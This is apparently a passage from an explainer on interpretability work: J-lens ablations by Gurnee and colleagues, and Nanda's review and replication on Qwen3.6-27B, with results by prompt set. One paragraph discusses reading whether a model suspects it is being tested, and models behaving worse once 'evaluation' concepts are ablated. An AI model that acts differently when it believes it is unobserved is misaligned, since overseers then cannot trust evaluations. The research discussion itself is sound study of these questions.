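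Gurnee and colleagues also removed many concepts at once by ablating the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a band of layers, excluding vectors for tokens among the model's ten most likely outputs. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were nearly unaffected. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately, which fits the idea that the J-lens shows intermediate results the model would otherwise have to write down. The experiment doesn't identify which of the ten removed words the model needed.

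### Nanda's review and replication

Anthropic asked Nanda to write a public review of the work by Gurnee and colleagues. He accepts the core claims about working memory and agrees that the J-lens reads that memory better than the logit lens does. He found the swaps on multi-step problems most persuasive, because replacing a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output changes the answer.

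He is more cautious about the finer claims and about using the J-lens in practice. He expects it to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, and would like data on how often this happens. He thinks it is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them. If the lens indicated that a model suspected it was being tested, he would become only moderately more confident that it did.

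Nanda also doubts interventions after which the model writes a long response. Suppose an experimenter ablates words such as "fake" and "evaluation", and the model starts to behave worse. The ablation may have removed the model's internal representation that it might be in a test. But it may only have stopped the model from writing those words, which could also change its behavior because what a model has already written affects what it does next. Measuring only the next token reduces this problem, because the result is recorded before any changed text can influence it.

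Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B. They fitted a J-lens on 25 sequences and wrote new versions of the six prompt sets. They summarized the ranks with the harmonic mean (one divided by the mean reciprocal rank), so ranks of 1 and 1,000 average about 2. For swaps, they measured the change in the probability of the new correct answer. They compared the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept with the vectors for its Chinese translation and the answer, and with the logit lens.

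| Prompt set | Result on Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated for both reading and swaps |
| Typo | Replicated |
| Association | Low score, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Multihop | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The multihop result matters most for claims about reasoning, because we would expect it if the intermediate concept's vector worked by containing some of the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. That is plausible, but if so, these questions can't confirm that Qwen reasons through the intermediate concept. He says the failures on poetry and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the experiment or from a weaker model.

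The association result depends on judgment. The prompts allowed only one correct word, and Nanda saw from examples that related words ranked much higher than others. This suggests that the lens was detecting something relevant, but he made that judgment after seeing the lists.

The replication also found tokens that nobody would have chosen as targets. On ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and puns, the J-lens listed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". To test whether the model used these tokens, Nanda and his colleagues pushed its internal states away from the tokens' directions. The model then recognized puns and wordplay less often. For example, it responded to a joke about a boiled egg being "hard to beat" with serious advice about breakfast.

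The researchers had picked the prompts because these tokens were prominent in them, and they tuned the strength of the push separately for each prompt. Pushing at a single position didn't work, and ablating the tokens had little effect. Nanda's best guess is that the tokens represent a real attempt to work out the meaning, but he acknowledges that they could be a side effect of that attempt, or that the push may have disrupted the model.
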